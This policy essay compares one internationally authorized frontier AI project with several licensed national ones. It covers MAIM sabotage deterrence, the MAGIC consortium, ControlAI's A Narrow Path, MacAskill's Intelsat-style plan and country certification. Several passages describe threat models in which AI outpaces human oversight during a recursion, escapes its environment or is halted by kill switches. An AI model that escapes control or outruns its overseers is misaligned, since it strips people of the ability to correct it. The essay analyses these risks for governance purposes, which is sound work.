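# One internationally authorized frontier AI project or several licensed national ones

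## What a joint authorization would have to decide

A frontier AI project trains or improves AI systems at or beyond the most capable level that exists. A handful of companies, most of them American, run the leading ones today. Some strategists expect governments to treat such projects much as they once treated a rival's nuclear program, watching them closely and perhaps trying to disable one that goes too far. A government that both makes and faces this threat has a reason to agree with its rivals on which projects to leave alone. Such an agreement is a joint authorization, in which several states decide that a named project may go ahead and that none of them should attack it. They could authorize a single project and forbid all others, or authorize several national projects under common rules.

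### Why rivals fear success and failure alike

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is the best-known account of the threat. It is about how other states would react if one state tried to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organization. Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

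The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* argues that when a state builds superintelligence, its rivals lose whether or not the state keeps control of it. If the state keeps control, it could speed up all its later military research. Its AI could find rivals' nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or it could develop a missile defense good enough to remove a rival's ability to strike back. The newsletter calls the end point a strategic monopoly, a lead so large that its holder could dominate all other states. If the state loses control, the superintelligence endangers its makers and their allies along with their enemies.

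Building carefully may not calm rivals. Better safety work makes it less likely that the builder will lose control of the system, but more likely that it will end up with a working system it could use to dominate them. Promises may not help much either. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) remark in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances of peaceful use. To address both fears, a joint authorization would have to settle who holds the finished system as well as certify that the project is safe.

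Hendrycks and colleagues infer that rivals would not wait to find out, but would threaten to sabotage the project, and that some would carry out the threat. They call this regime Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and think it could arise without a treaty, requiring only a shared recognition of the situation. The parallel is loose, as Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, whereas sabotage under MAIM would come before the feared event. The prospect of sabotage could deter even if nobody could tell who was responsible.

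Under MAIM, a state can expect to lose its project if any one capable rival finds the risk unacceptable. This affects who has to sign an authorization. Two friendly governments could not protect a project by approving it if a third government that could disable it had taken no part and still feared it.

Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research organization RAND, and several colleagues objected that a state loses about as much by halting its own project as by having it sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a determined state would have to spend heavily on hardening its data centers, which would reveal its intentions. Rehman's objection is strong against MAIM as a way to stop a race. It is weaker against authorization, which requires only that rivals might attack and that the project's owners would give something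 up to prevent it.

### The activity that rivals fear most

Some stages of AI development alarm rivals more than others. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an intelligence recursion, which they define as fully autonomous AI research and development, where AI systems design the next generation, which designs the one after it. Research in which people use AI as an aid does not count. They give the example of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times the pace of a person. In raw pace, ten thousand copies would equal a million researchers. They do not assume that progress would speed up by anything like that factor, but they note that even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

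A recursion may be the shortest route to a strategic monopoly, because a state that starts first could pull away before others respond. It is also a plausible way to lose control, since the research would move faster than people could oversee it and nobody can rehearse the later stages without running them. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that in a recursion at full speed, "losing control is highly likely and the default." Competition makes this worse by pushing officials to accept more risk. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. The paper warns that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind.

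Hendrycks and Khoja treat recursion as a red line, an activity that would clearly justify disruption, and they expect that a state attempting it would alarm even its allies. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether any state could gain a decisive advantage when the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lead of months could become overwhelming once one side had automated its research. David Abecassis argues that a recursion might run its course in days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to react, but Hendrycks and Khoja counter that most projections are for months to years. No one has run a recursion, so no experiment has settled either dispute. On either estimate, states that waited until a recursion had started to negotiate an authorization could easily finish too late, because negotiations among great powers are slow.

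How close AI is to building its own successors is also in dispute. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as writing that AI cannot yet do this without human intervention but may be able to in the near future. Two months earlier, JS Denain of the research organization Epoch AI was more reserved in an interview published as *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026). Denain did not think the figures released by OpenAI and Anthropic were strong evidence of imminent full automation, though he was impressed by a chart showing that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents doubled every month.

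Amodei points out that AI's contribution to AI research is a broad spectrum, from chores such as writing data-filtering code to designing successor systems without human help. The signatories to an authorization would have to decide where on that spectrum permission becomes necessary. Otherwise, two governments could sign the same text and then disagree about whether a laboratory needed permission.

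### What the 2025 plan leaves open

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades. While it lasts, they want states to accept some inspection of data centers so that rivals can, as far as outsiders are able, distinguish a destabilizing project from a facility that merely runs consumer services, and leave the latter alone. This protects harmless activity but not yet the dangerous kind.

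The paper's conclusion goes further, stating that after a period of economic growth and better relations, "a slow, multilaterally supervised intelligence recursion" could proceed and eventually produce a superintelligence. It sets two conditions, a low tolerance for risk and negotiated sharing of the benefits. An appendix adds that any attempt should take place in a controlled environment after extensive preparation, and that meaningful human inspection would greatly slow the process. The paper presents this delay as the only way to keep capabilities from advancing faster than safeguards.

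The paper does not specify how many projects would take part. The phrase "multilaterally supervised" does not settle this, since several governments could supervise one laboratory or five. Some passages suggest several projects. The paper calls its plan the Multipolar Strategy, favors a regime of several responsible states over one state's dominance, and rejects the pursuit of a monopoly over advanced AI, a category in which it includes even a "CERN for AI," an international consortium modeled on the European physics laboratory. But an agreement to share benefits matters most where the partners do not each own a system, and a "controlled environment" is easier to picture as one site than as many.

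The preference for many powers in *Superintelligence Strategy* should probably not decide how many projects to authorize. Most of its case against monopoly concerns one state's bid for dominance during a standoff, when rivals have agreed to nothing. A recursion after a détente, with every major power involved, is a different situation. Hendrycks and Khoja, writing six months later, expect deterrence to mature into a system of international verification, and they also leave the number of projects open.

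### Sole mandate and licensing

A joint authorization could take two basic forms. A sole mandate would let one project develop the most advanced AI and forbid everyone else to do so, including the companies and agencies of the states that signed. Licensing would let several national projects do so, provided each met the same rules and accepted the same checks. Projects without a license would still be forbidden.

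| | Sole mandate | Licensing |
|---|---|---|
| Who may build | One project, which the states name together | Each national project that meets the common rules |
| What the states forbid | All other frontier development, their own included | Frontier development without a license or beyond its terms |
| What inspectors must check | That no second project exists, and that the one project keeps to its terms | That no unlicensed project exists, and that every licensed project keeps to its terms |
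| Who controls the result | Whoever governs the project, presumably a joint body | Each license holder, within the common rules |

The work in the third row differs between the two designs. Suppose inspectors find a data center in the middle of a very large training run. Under a sole mandate, they need to know little more than its location, because any frontier run outside the named project is a violation. Under licensing, they must also learn what kind of run it is, whether the license covers it, and perhaps how much of the research the AI systems are doing by themselves. Under both designs, inspectors must find undeclared facilities.

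The last row concerns the two fears behind MAIM. A sole mandate could go to a project that many states own and staff or, in principle, to one country's laboratory that the others have agreed to tolerate. The second option would give that country the monopoly its rivals fear, so the table is based on a joint body. Licensing lets each major power keep its own systems, so no one has to trust a shared institution with the only copy. But the licensed powers remain competitors, and one of them could still pull ahead or lose control.

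In both cases the states must also define which training runs count as frontier. The usual proposal is a compute threshold, the number of operations above which a training run needs permission. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, analyzes a similar agreement in which NATO members and China cap the computation used for training and later raise the cap in steps. Finke recommends founding a new organization at the start and having it specify the conditions for safe development after a fixed initial period.

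Two of Finke's observations apply to either form of authorization. First, models trained under a fixed cap on computation keep getting more capable as algorithms and data improve. An exclusive right to train above a fixed threshold would therefore mean less each year unless someone kept revising the threshold. Second, the signatories need to agree on why they are limiting AI as well as on the limit. If one government worries mainly about extinction and another about military balance or unemployment, they will judge differently whether a project has become safe enough to proceed.

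### The separate question of merging a country's companies

In American debate, "a single project" often means combining the country's AI companies into one national effort. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, suggested a Manhattan Project for AI in 2024. From China's perspective, this would be one of several national projects, without international authorization, and it would not settle anything between states.

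Hendrycks and colleagues treat the two questions separately. Among states, their options range from AI weapons capability for everyone, through capability limited to a group of responsible states, to one state's strategic monopoly. Domestically, the options range from no government involvement, through light legislation such as mandatory testing, to nationalization. Hendrycks and colleagues choose the middle option for both questions, but a government could combine the options differently. It could nationalize its laboratories and hold one of several licenses, or leave its companies in private hands and join a sole mandate, which would bar all those companies from frontier development.

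Licensing brings one domestic choice into the negotiations, because the parties must decide whether each license goes to a state or to a company. If each state receives a single license, a country with several leading developers has to choose one of them, merge them or make them share it. If each company can apply, a state with only one strong developer could object that a rival with several has more chances to get a license.

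### Who the frontier developers are in December 2026

The United States is the country with several frontier AI projects. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI make the strongest public models, and *Progress Report* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes a study of the most capable internal models at those three companies and Meta. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) refers more loosely to "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one capability index, found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to about the end of 2025 was American.

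China's leading developers, among them DeepSeek and Moonshot, are months behind. In the same Epoch AI data, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the US government's testing center put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind in April. The headline refers to Moonshot's Kimi, which in July beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on a popular ranking of text models. Opus 4.8 had stopped being Anthropic's flagship the month before, so the result shows that the gap had narrowed, but not that it had closed. In the most recent estimate, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported on November 27 that the lag could widen to nine months as export controls tighten.

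*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, puts the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. That figure compares scores, and even a small difference in score can take many months to close. For now, the fairest estimate of the time gap is roughly seven to nine months, though the summer showed that one release can shift it.

Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, believes that making the risk from superintelligence very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead is much shorter than that, so Lifland concludes that international coordination is probably necessary. In a May 2026 policy essay, Anthropic argued instead for widening the lead to 12 to 24 months by stopping chip smuggling and the copying of American models. It said such a lead would also help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. Chinese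 officials who reason along the lines of MAIM might see that lead as the start of a monopoly.

Today's gap between American and Chinese models may also be a poor guide to the gap under an agreement. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask what would happen if American companies slowed down. They separate what China achieves with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States, for example through smuggled chips or distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). If much of China's progress depends on the United States, an American slowdown would slow China too, and China would have more to gain from joining a joint project than its present models suggest. If little of it does, China could catch up while American companies waited, and it would enter the negotiations as a near equal with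 its own project to license.

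## The case for a single authorized project

If China can catch up while American companies wait, whoever slows down first is at a disadvantage. Developers who believe a rival is a few months behind are unlikely to spend a year on safety tests, however dangerous they think the technology is. Advocates of a single authorized project want to remove this pressure. If states let only one project build the most advanced AI, its managers can stop for a year without anyone overtaking them.

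*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three risks that advocates of a single project hope to avoid. First, the United States could lose the race. Second, racing could lead to war, partly because governments cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so two rivals might both expect to win, and partly because governments might hand more decisions about nuclear weapons to machines. Third, both sides could neglect safety until people lost control of AI altogether. Rendall and colleagues do not ask for a single project, but want the United States to work on safety, alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race to superintelligence that China does not yet appear determined to run. If they are right about China, governments could still avoid a race without a measure as drastic as a world monopoly.

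Even if Washington and Beijing settled their differences, companies could still race one another. Finke notes that today's frontier developers see one another as competitors within countries as well as across borders. In a joint project, they could devote a larger share of their effort to safety research, more people would have a say, and states could continue to restrict the project as needed. Finke thinks this would affect risk only indirectly, because a joint project frees people and money for safety work but doesn't solve the technical problems. Finke also identifies two drawbacks. Founding the project would take perhaps unprecedented coordination, and if the project succeeded, it could become powerful relative to any single signatory state.

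### The Multinational AGI Consortium

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed the simplest form of a sole mandate, in which states would jointly found a consortium and give it that mandate. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks.

Some proposals in 2023 relied on auditors to test a system after its developer had built it. Hausenloy and colleagues thought this too late, because a system might become dangerous during training. Governments do not wait for someone to engineer a new biological weapon before they regulate it. Hausenloy and colleagues infer that overseers must be present before and during training and able to stop it, which they think requires one central facility and a ban on all others. They describe their proposed consortium as exclusive, safety-focused, secure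 and collective.

Only MAGIC would be allowed to train a model using more than a set amount of computation, which Hausenloy and colleagues suggested setting at 10^24 operations (FLOP). Governments would order cloud-computing providers, which already track the size of their customers' training runs, to block anything larger. Later, governments would also track advanced chips and deny chips, chip designs and chipmaking machines to states that stayed out or broke the rules. This looked manageable in 2023, when the researcher Lennart Heim estimated that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips for a leading model. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that MAGIC would have to keep lowering the threshold as algorithms became more efficient.

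Safety would determine how fast the project moved. MAGIC's researchers would begin with models at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and look for designs whose workings people can interpret and whose abilities have known limits. They would first have to match existing models with designs they could prove safe, then extend the models' abilities slowly. If a proof failed, they would stop building and wait for new evidence. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that they have little empirical evidence for such designs. They also expect a "safety tax", meaning that restricted systems do less and earn less, so unsafe ones win in open competition.

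The need to accept a weaker design is a better reason for a monopoly than the argument about timing. Overseers with the power to abort a training run could work in five laboratories as well as in one. But five competing laboratories would not all choose a design they knew was weaker unless a common rule forced them to. The choice between a single project and licensing depends largely on whether a common rule could do that.

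MAGIC would sit in a neutral country, such as Singapore, and keep its sensitive systems off the internet. Its scientists would work in compartmentalized teams and undergo background checks and lifestyle monitoring. They would face prison for leaks and could not take similar jobs afterwards. Some of their findings would be dangerous in themselves. For example, if they learned to get the same ability from a smaller model, anyone who stole the method could use it to make the largest models far stronger. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that large secrets can be kept, citing the Manhattan Project, which the US military concealed from 1942 to 1946 while some 130,000 people worked on it. It is a poor precedent because, although the public didn't know about the bomb, spies at Los Alamos passed its design to the Soviet Union.

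Secrecy would also slow the science. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that several groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety, and they suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. A single authorized project could therefore include several sites, provided that they did not compete and one body governed them all.

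The collective feature concerns who joins and who benefits. Powerful states such as the United States and China could champion MAGIC, but every country could become a member. MAGIC would first share scientific results, perhaps from successors to AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins, because giving them to one more country costs almost nothing. General-purpose systems would come later, and the members would then need rules for dividing the income. Hausenloy and colleagues see a conflict between open membership and tight security, so they would have many states join the moratorium but let few people into the most sensitive research. Rivals also fear who will hold the finished system, and the plan settles that less fully than who benefits, because a government with no scientists in the most sensitive research would have to trust the governments that had some.

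### What MAGIC leaves to others

MAGIC would not affect most AI. Companies could keep building narrow systems, such as those that read medical images or detect fraud. Hausenloy and colleagues do not try to deal with the misuse of weaker models. They suggest a second, lower threshold, above which national authorities would require reports and audits.

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) adds detail to this proposal. Only MAGIC could develop AI above a "moratorium threshold". Between that and a lower "danger threshold", companies could go ahead if they convinced a MAGIC-certified regulator that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. MAGIC would set both thresholds. Even this proposal for a single project therefore includes licensing for weaker models.

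Miotti also wanted an emergency "kill switch" that would let officials halt a training run or withdraw a model from use. They would rehearse using it, for example by arranging with OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

Hausenloy and colleagues expressly set aside whether governments would accept a moratorium and what laws would enforce it. They expect that the United States and a few other countries could impose national bans first and build a treaty on them. They say little about how MAGIC's members would vote or what each would pay. Miotti added incentives (technical expertise for members and export controls on chips for states that stayed out) and a timetable under which most major AI powers would sign within 12 months of the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) provided a draft text that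 month, but the powers did not sign it. Leading developers have since gone far beyond the proposed cap of 10^24, which Miotti described as about the size of ChatGPT, so a government that adopted it now would ban ordinary commercial training along with the race.

### A ban first, in *A Narrow Path*

MAGIC and the moratorium were to arrive together. ControlAI, the advocacy group where Miotti works, later put the ban first in its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*. In Phase 0, countries would pass laws meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. These laws would prohibit AI systems that improve other AI systems or can escape from their environment, require that models stay within predictable bounds, and require licenses for models above a certain size. Phase 1 would add international institutions, including a joint research project called GUARD, to keep these rules from collapsing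 under geopolitical rivalry. In Phase 2, scientists would learn to measure intelligence and to engineer AI that is safe by design, as a basis for far more powerful systems under human control.

A joint project of this kind would spend its early years on research that makes a later authorization possible. The advantage is that states need not agree at the start on who may build superintelligence. But the laws of Phase 0 would have to work with little international support, and some readers who replied to the plan on the forum LessWrong doubted its rule against AI improving AI. One said the rule would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. ControlAI answered that the rule covers only "found systems", which mathematical optimization produces, and not software that people write. Another reader asked whether that definition covered nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT.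 It does cover them, because developers train all such models by optimization.

Another participant in the discussion suggested that industry would accept GUARD more readily if it could raise money as companies do, by selling stock and subscriptions.

### "Intelsat for AGI"

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes a project with shareholders, modeled on Intelsat, the international body that set up the first global communications satellite network. The note was published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to very advanced AI. MacAskill calls it work in progress, does not plan to pursue this line of research for now, and is sure that many of the specifics are wrong. He went into detail anyway because some event might suddenly change political opinion, and leaders might then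 found an international project in a hurry.

MacAskill wants the project to have at least a short monopoly on developing AGI, for three reasons:

- The project could slow down during an intelligence explosion, the burst of progress that a recursion might set off. MacAskill thinks that even pauses of a few months would be worth a great deal.
- It could favor uses with less economic or military value over others, and ban some especially dangerous uses outright.
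- It could protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, more easily.

His other main aim is to prevent any single country from gaining control of superintelligence. He thinks most of the gains come from achieving both aims together.

The route to the monopoly is very different from MAGIC's. Members would stop frontier training outside the project, and the project would also outspend everyone. It would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Governments could help by ordering chips years ahead and clearing the way for power plants. MacAskill thinks this should start fairly soon, because by the end of the decade the largest run could cost a trillion dollars and politicians might balk at funding it. He acknowledges that AGI would arrive earlier as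 a result, but would gladly accept this if the developers could then stop and start as they saw fit. The trade is worthwhile only if the project has no close rivals when it wants to stop. If China stayed out and remained a few months behind, the larger runs would have brought AGI nearer without giving the developers any extra time to pause.

Under the draft treaty that MacAskill appends to the note, development would follow a responsible scaling policy, a set of tests and safeguards tied to how capable the models become. The policy would need approval by two-thirds of the votes. Miotti attacked such policies in 2023, when companies wrote their own, partly because a company could break its policy at will and partly because the policies allowed development to continue until testers found a danger. A treaty would fix the first problem, but it would fix the second only if the members wrote a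 policy that made the developer prove safety beforehand.

### Owners and votes

The project would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, would be included because the semiconductor industry depends on them. Ideally, the smaller countries would form a coalition before negotiating with the United States, to strengthen their bargaining position. MacAskill concedes that the group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get some meaningful international control.

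MacAskill would invite China, but not as a founder, because he presumes that the United States would not accept it as one. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. Other governments and large companies could buy in later.

| Shareholder | Equity | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Invests in proportion |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Invest in proportion |
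| All countries "in good standing" | 10% | Half in equal parts per country, half by population |
| Later buyers | 23% | For sale in stages, to pay for successive training runs; companies get no vote |

Votes follow equity. A simple majority decides most matters, so the United States can decide them alone. MacAskill intends this, both to make the plan acceptable in Washington and to keep decisions quick. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, although the draft treaty mentions only the votes. These decisions include choosing the company, releasing a model or its weights, amending the treaty, and limiting the values that developers train into the AI, so that it is not loyal to any one country or person. How much the two-thirds rule restrains the United States depends on who holds the other 48 percent. Pausing development is not on the list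 of major decisions. The United States would therefore largely control the ability to pause, which is MacAskill's main reason for wanting a monopoly, within whatever scaling policy the members had approved.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that giving other countries influence over a small number of decisions may secure most of the benefits of an international project. Under this design, the United States would run the project from day to day, which should keep it feasible and avoid some bureaucracy.

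### Guards against the largest member

Some of the safeguards are physical. Half of the project's data centers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centers, in case the United States tried to seize them after the project had built AGI. The switches resemble the threat of sabotage under MAIM, except that all the founders would have agreed to them beforehand, and China and Russia would not have access to them.

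The project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, if that proves technically feasible. Decrypting them would require the consent of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine governments. A commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, the companion report on the satellite body, contrasts this with the original Intelsat, whose members shared all the technical information. The commenter also credits MacAskill with the point that countries in a joint project have less reason to build their own frontier AI and perhaps publish it.

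Splitting the weights would protect a stored copy of the model better than a running one. A computer needs the weights in usable form to run the model, and half of the computers running it would be in the United States. The kill switches have a similar gap, since shutting down a data center would not stop someone from using a copy already taken out of it.

MacAskill would make the founding arrangement interim, requiring members to replace it within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if an intelligence explosion is large enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government, so its first rules should not be permanent. In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill wants every major new institution of this kind to lapse after some period unless states reauthorize it. However, a deadline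 binds the weaker members at least as much as the strongest one, and by then the project might be hard for anyone to refuse.

### Rewards for staying out of the race

Countries outside the project could also benefit from it. A non-member would be "in good standing" if it verifiably had not trained models above 10^27 FLOP without the project's permission and had not attacked member countries, including by cyberattack. It would then receive part of the equity, cheap but restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Members would exclude countries that were neither members nor in good standing from AI-related trade. Only members could buy the most advanced chips.

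For a small country, these terms are probably better than anything it could get alone. They are less attractive to China, which has its own frontier developers and could not block a decision. The promise about sovereignty is also the kind of assurance that Hendrycks and Khoja expected Russia to ignore. MacAskill's plan would protect the project from attack only if the material rewards kept its most capable rival from feeling threatened.

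The United States would gain partners to share the cost, foreign talent, and priority access to scarce chips and the machines that make them. If it refused, other countries could withhold those machines or sell them to China, bar their citizens from working on American projects, or close their markets. MacAskill also suggests that some might threaten to strike data centers. He grants that such moves look far-fetched now, but thinks they would become more likely if governments believed that superintelligence was close. He thinks governments probably won't believe this. If leaders think only that AI will matter as much as electricity did, sharing the cost would be a larger part of the case for a single project.

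### The licensing clause

In his summary of the plan, MacAskill has members ban all frontier training outside the project, but his draft treaty is looser and includes a licensing clause. A member may train a model above 10^27 FLOP if the project approves and overseers can verify that the member is not giving the model the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. Countries outside the project keep their good standing as long as they do not exceed the threshold without permission, which implies that they could request permission too. The threshold is a thousand times the cap suggested for MAGIC, and the project could change it as algorithms improved.

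The draft therefore keeps exclusive only AI that could start an intelligence recursion. According to another note in the series, summarized by Forethought, an international project should have this narrower monopoly, restricting only the most dangerous abilities, above all the ability to do AI research, while encouraging useful ones such as forecasting. This would give companies more reason to support the project and countries less reason to race against it. Forethought is unsure whether developers can separate abilities in this way. Coding will be the hard case, because it is both one of the most valuable things AI companies sell and a large part of AI research.

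Under this treaty, the body that issues licenses would also be the leading developer, with an American majority on ordinary votes. A Chinese laboratory applying for a license would be asking its main competitor for permission.

### The alternatives that MacAskill weighs

MacAskill prefers his plan for an international project to an American government project because partners would limit what any one country could do with the technology, which would reduce the risk of an AI-enabled dictatorship. It would also have more legitimacy and probably share its benefits more widely. Pooling resources might give it a longer lead, and so more room to pause and less pressure to build dangerous weapons. But involving more governments would mean more bureaucracy and more places from which secrets could leak. The project could fall behind if it were slow, or lose control of its AI if it were incompetent.

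MacAskill expects a joint project to have a better chance of a monopoly than regulated private companies would, and therefore to reduce racing, and probably to have better security. The drawbacks are less innovation and more danger that someone will abuse the concentrated power. A project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but MacAskill thinks it much less feasible, and he worries about concessions to authoritarian governments and deadlock in the Security Council. His objection is strongest if the aim is to found a project quickly. Leaving China out is the bigger problem if the aim is to keep rivals from sabotaging the project, and MacAskill counts the resulting risk of racing or conflict against his plan.

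He thinks an international project is the most desirable of the feasible options, but says he is not confident of it. He worries most that such a regime would be unusual, that it could be bureaucratic and make bad decisions, and that it would concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would. His three alternatives do not include several national projects under common rules, which China would probably ask for if its other option were a minority stake in an American-led company.

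## The case for several licensed national projects

Supporters of several projects first point to how a rival might respond to a single one. Hendrycks and colleagues direct their criticism of monopoly mainly at the proposed American Manhattan Project for AI. They picture the American government using its emergency powers over industry to send AI chips to a desert compound staffed by top researchers, many of them Chinese nationals. Satellites could easily find the compound, and a missile could destroy it. They do not expect China to wait quietly while the project ran. They describe several ways the project might end and call extreme escalation the typical outcome. In a milder outcome, the project outpaces China and stays under control but produces no superintelligence, and Beijing still treats the attempt as a severe provocation.

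Their historical evidence is weaker. They cite the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, who proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials who considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Nobody acted on either idea, and both countries built nuclear weapons. This is some evidence against the prediction of sabotage, though it fits the broader claim that great powers do not let a monopoly last.

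### The international version of a monopoly

A single project owned by many countries would be harder to dismiss in this way. Hendrycks and colleagues give their "CERN for AI" one sentence, in which they compare it to the Baruch Plan and note only that it has attracted less interest from policymakers. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States offered to put atomic energy under an international authority and to give up its bombs once the controls worked. The Soviet Union refused the plan, which would have required it to accept inspections and stop its own program while the United States still had the only bombs.

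A lack of interest is a weak objection, because an accident or a scare could change it within weeks. The Soviet refusal suggests a better objection. The side that is behind must trust the side that is ahead until the joint institution is running, as China would have to today.

Hendrycks and colleagues also use a table to sort policies by how much control they impose. In the row on weapons of mass destruction, the Baruch Plan appears again as the strict option, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, is the loose one. Between them are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check nuclear plants that states own and run, and the organization that polices the ban on chemical weapons. Here too, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend the middle option. For frontier AI, the nearest equivalent is probably a set of national projects under common inspection.

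These precedents support licensing less well than their place in the table suggests. The IAEA's inspectors mostly check that countries without nuclear weapons do not build any, and the ban on chemical weapons applies to every member. Neither arrangement has involved supervising several rivals while each developed the most dangerous form of a technology.

### Why several powers should have comparable AI

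The positive case for licensed national projects is that they would preserve parity among the major powers. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no superpower will accept a large disadvantage in AI, so an arrangement can last only if none has to. They point to the American nuclear monopoly, which gave way to mutual assured destruction. The two superpowers later protected that balance by limiting their missile defenses in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, so that each stayed vulnerable to the other's retaliation. For AI, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states agree not to fortify their largest data centers against attack, and they list a joint off-switch among the measures that could stabilize the standoff. Licensed projects would fit this arrangement well, since each major power would keep its own frontier project and some leverage over the others'.

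They want the group of powers to be small. Their plan would keep AI that could help make weapons away from terrorists and rogue states by tracking chips and guarding model weights. The responsible powers would still compete in chip manufacturing, drones and the wider economy.

Parity offers little to countries that are neither AI powers nor rogue states. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. A license to train frontier AI is useless to a government that cannot pay for the training run. If Russia could still sabotage the licensed projects, their owners would have to offer it something else, perhaps a share of the benefits. Supporters of a single project face the same problem, so the problem does not favor either design.

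### Certifying countries instead of companies

The Multipolar Strategy contains no procedure for approving a project. The most detailed procedure that would suit licensing predates MAIM and had a different purpose, protecting public safety. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify countries that meet them. Each country would then license its own developers.

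The idea comes from civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but it cannot ground an airline. National regulators enforce the standards. If the US Federal Aviation Administration decides that a country falls short of them, it can keep that country's airlines out of the United States. Similarly, ports can detain or turn away ships from countries that fail their audits.

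For AI, the participating countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country. They could also refuse to sell such a country chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade bans a condition of certification, so that every member has to write them into its own law. Normally, some government has to find the political will to punish a violator, and each hopes another will do it. Under this rule the punishment would happen by default, and governments that wanted to avoid it would have to organize. However, the founding members would need more political will at the start. If a key market left, others might follow, and the agreement could become looser or collapse. The import ban also has a practical weakness, which Trager and colleagues partly concede, because software is harder to control at a border than physical goods.

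A foreign inspector who examined OpenAI or DeepSeek closely enough to judge whether a model is safe would probably learn how to build it. This is the main reason for an international body to certify countries and leave companies to their home regulators. There is a precedent for the worry, since historians believe some states used the IAEA to acquire nuclear secrets. Trager and colleagues think even the wording of the international standards could reveal sensitive information, but that many useful tests would reveal little. A country too small to run its own regulator could ask the international body to monitor its companies.

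The proposal leaves out AI that a state builds directly for its military or intelligence services. This seemed reasonable in 2023, because American companies had invested about $47 billion in AI the year before, compared with about $3 billion from the federal government, and arms control tends to be slow. But under a joint authorization, licensing would have to cover government projects too, because a rival would fear an intelligence recursion inside a spy agency at least as much as one inside a company. The national regulator would then be supervising its own government.

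### One project, from application to renewal

Suppose the international body has certified China, and a developer in Shanghai wants to train a model with ten times the computation of its last one. The path below combines the licenses that Trager and colleagues propose with the national steps in Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), which sets out four possible institutions for frontier AI, starting with national regulation.

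Training a frontier model would require three licenses. The first is for the developer, which would have to show that its systems are secure and that it has followed the rules in the past. The second is for the data center operator, if it has more than about 1,000 advanced chips, and it could rent them only to license holders. The third is for the training run. Trager and colleagues would require it above 10^24 FLOP, a threshold that regulators would adjust as algorithms improved. In this application, the developer would describe the data, training method and hardware it planned to use. Belfield would eventually also require a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those required of nuclear plant operators.

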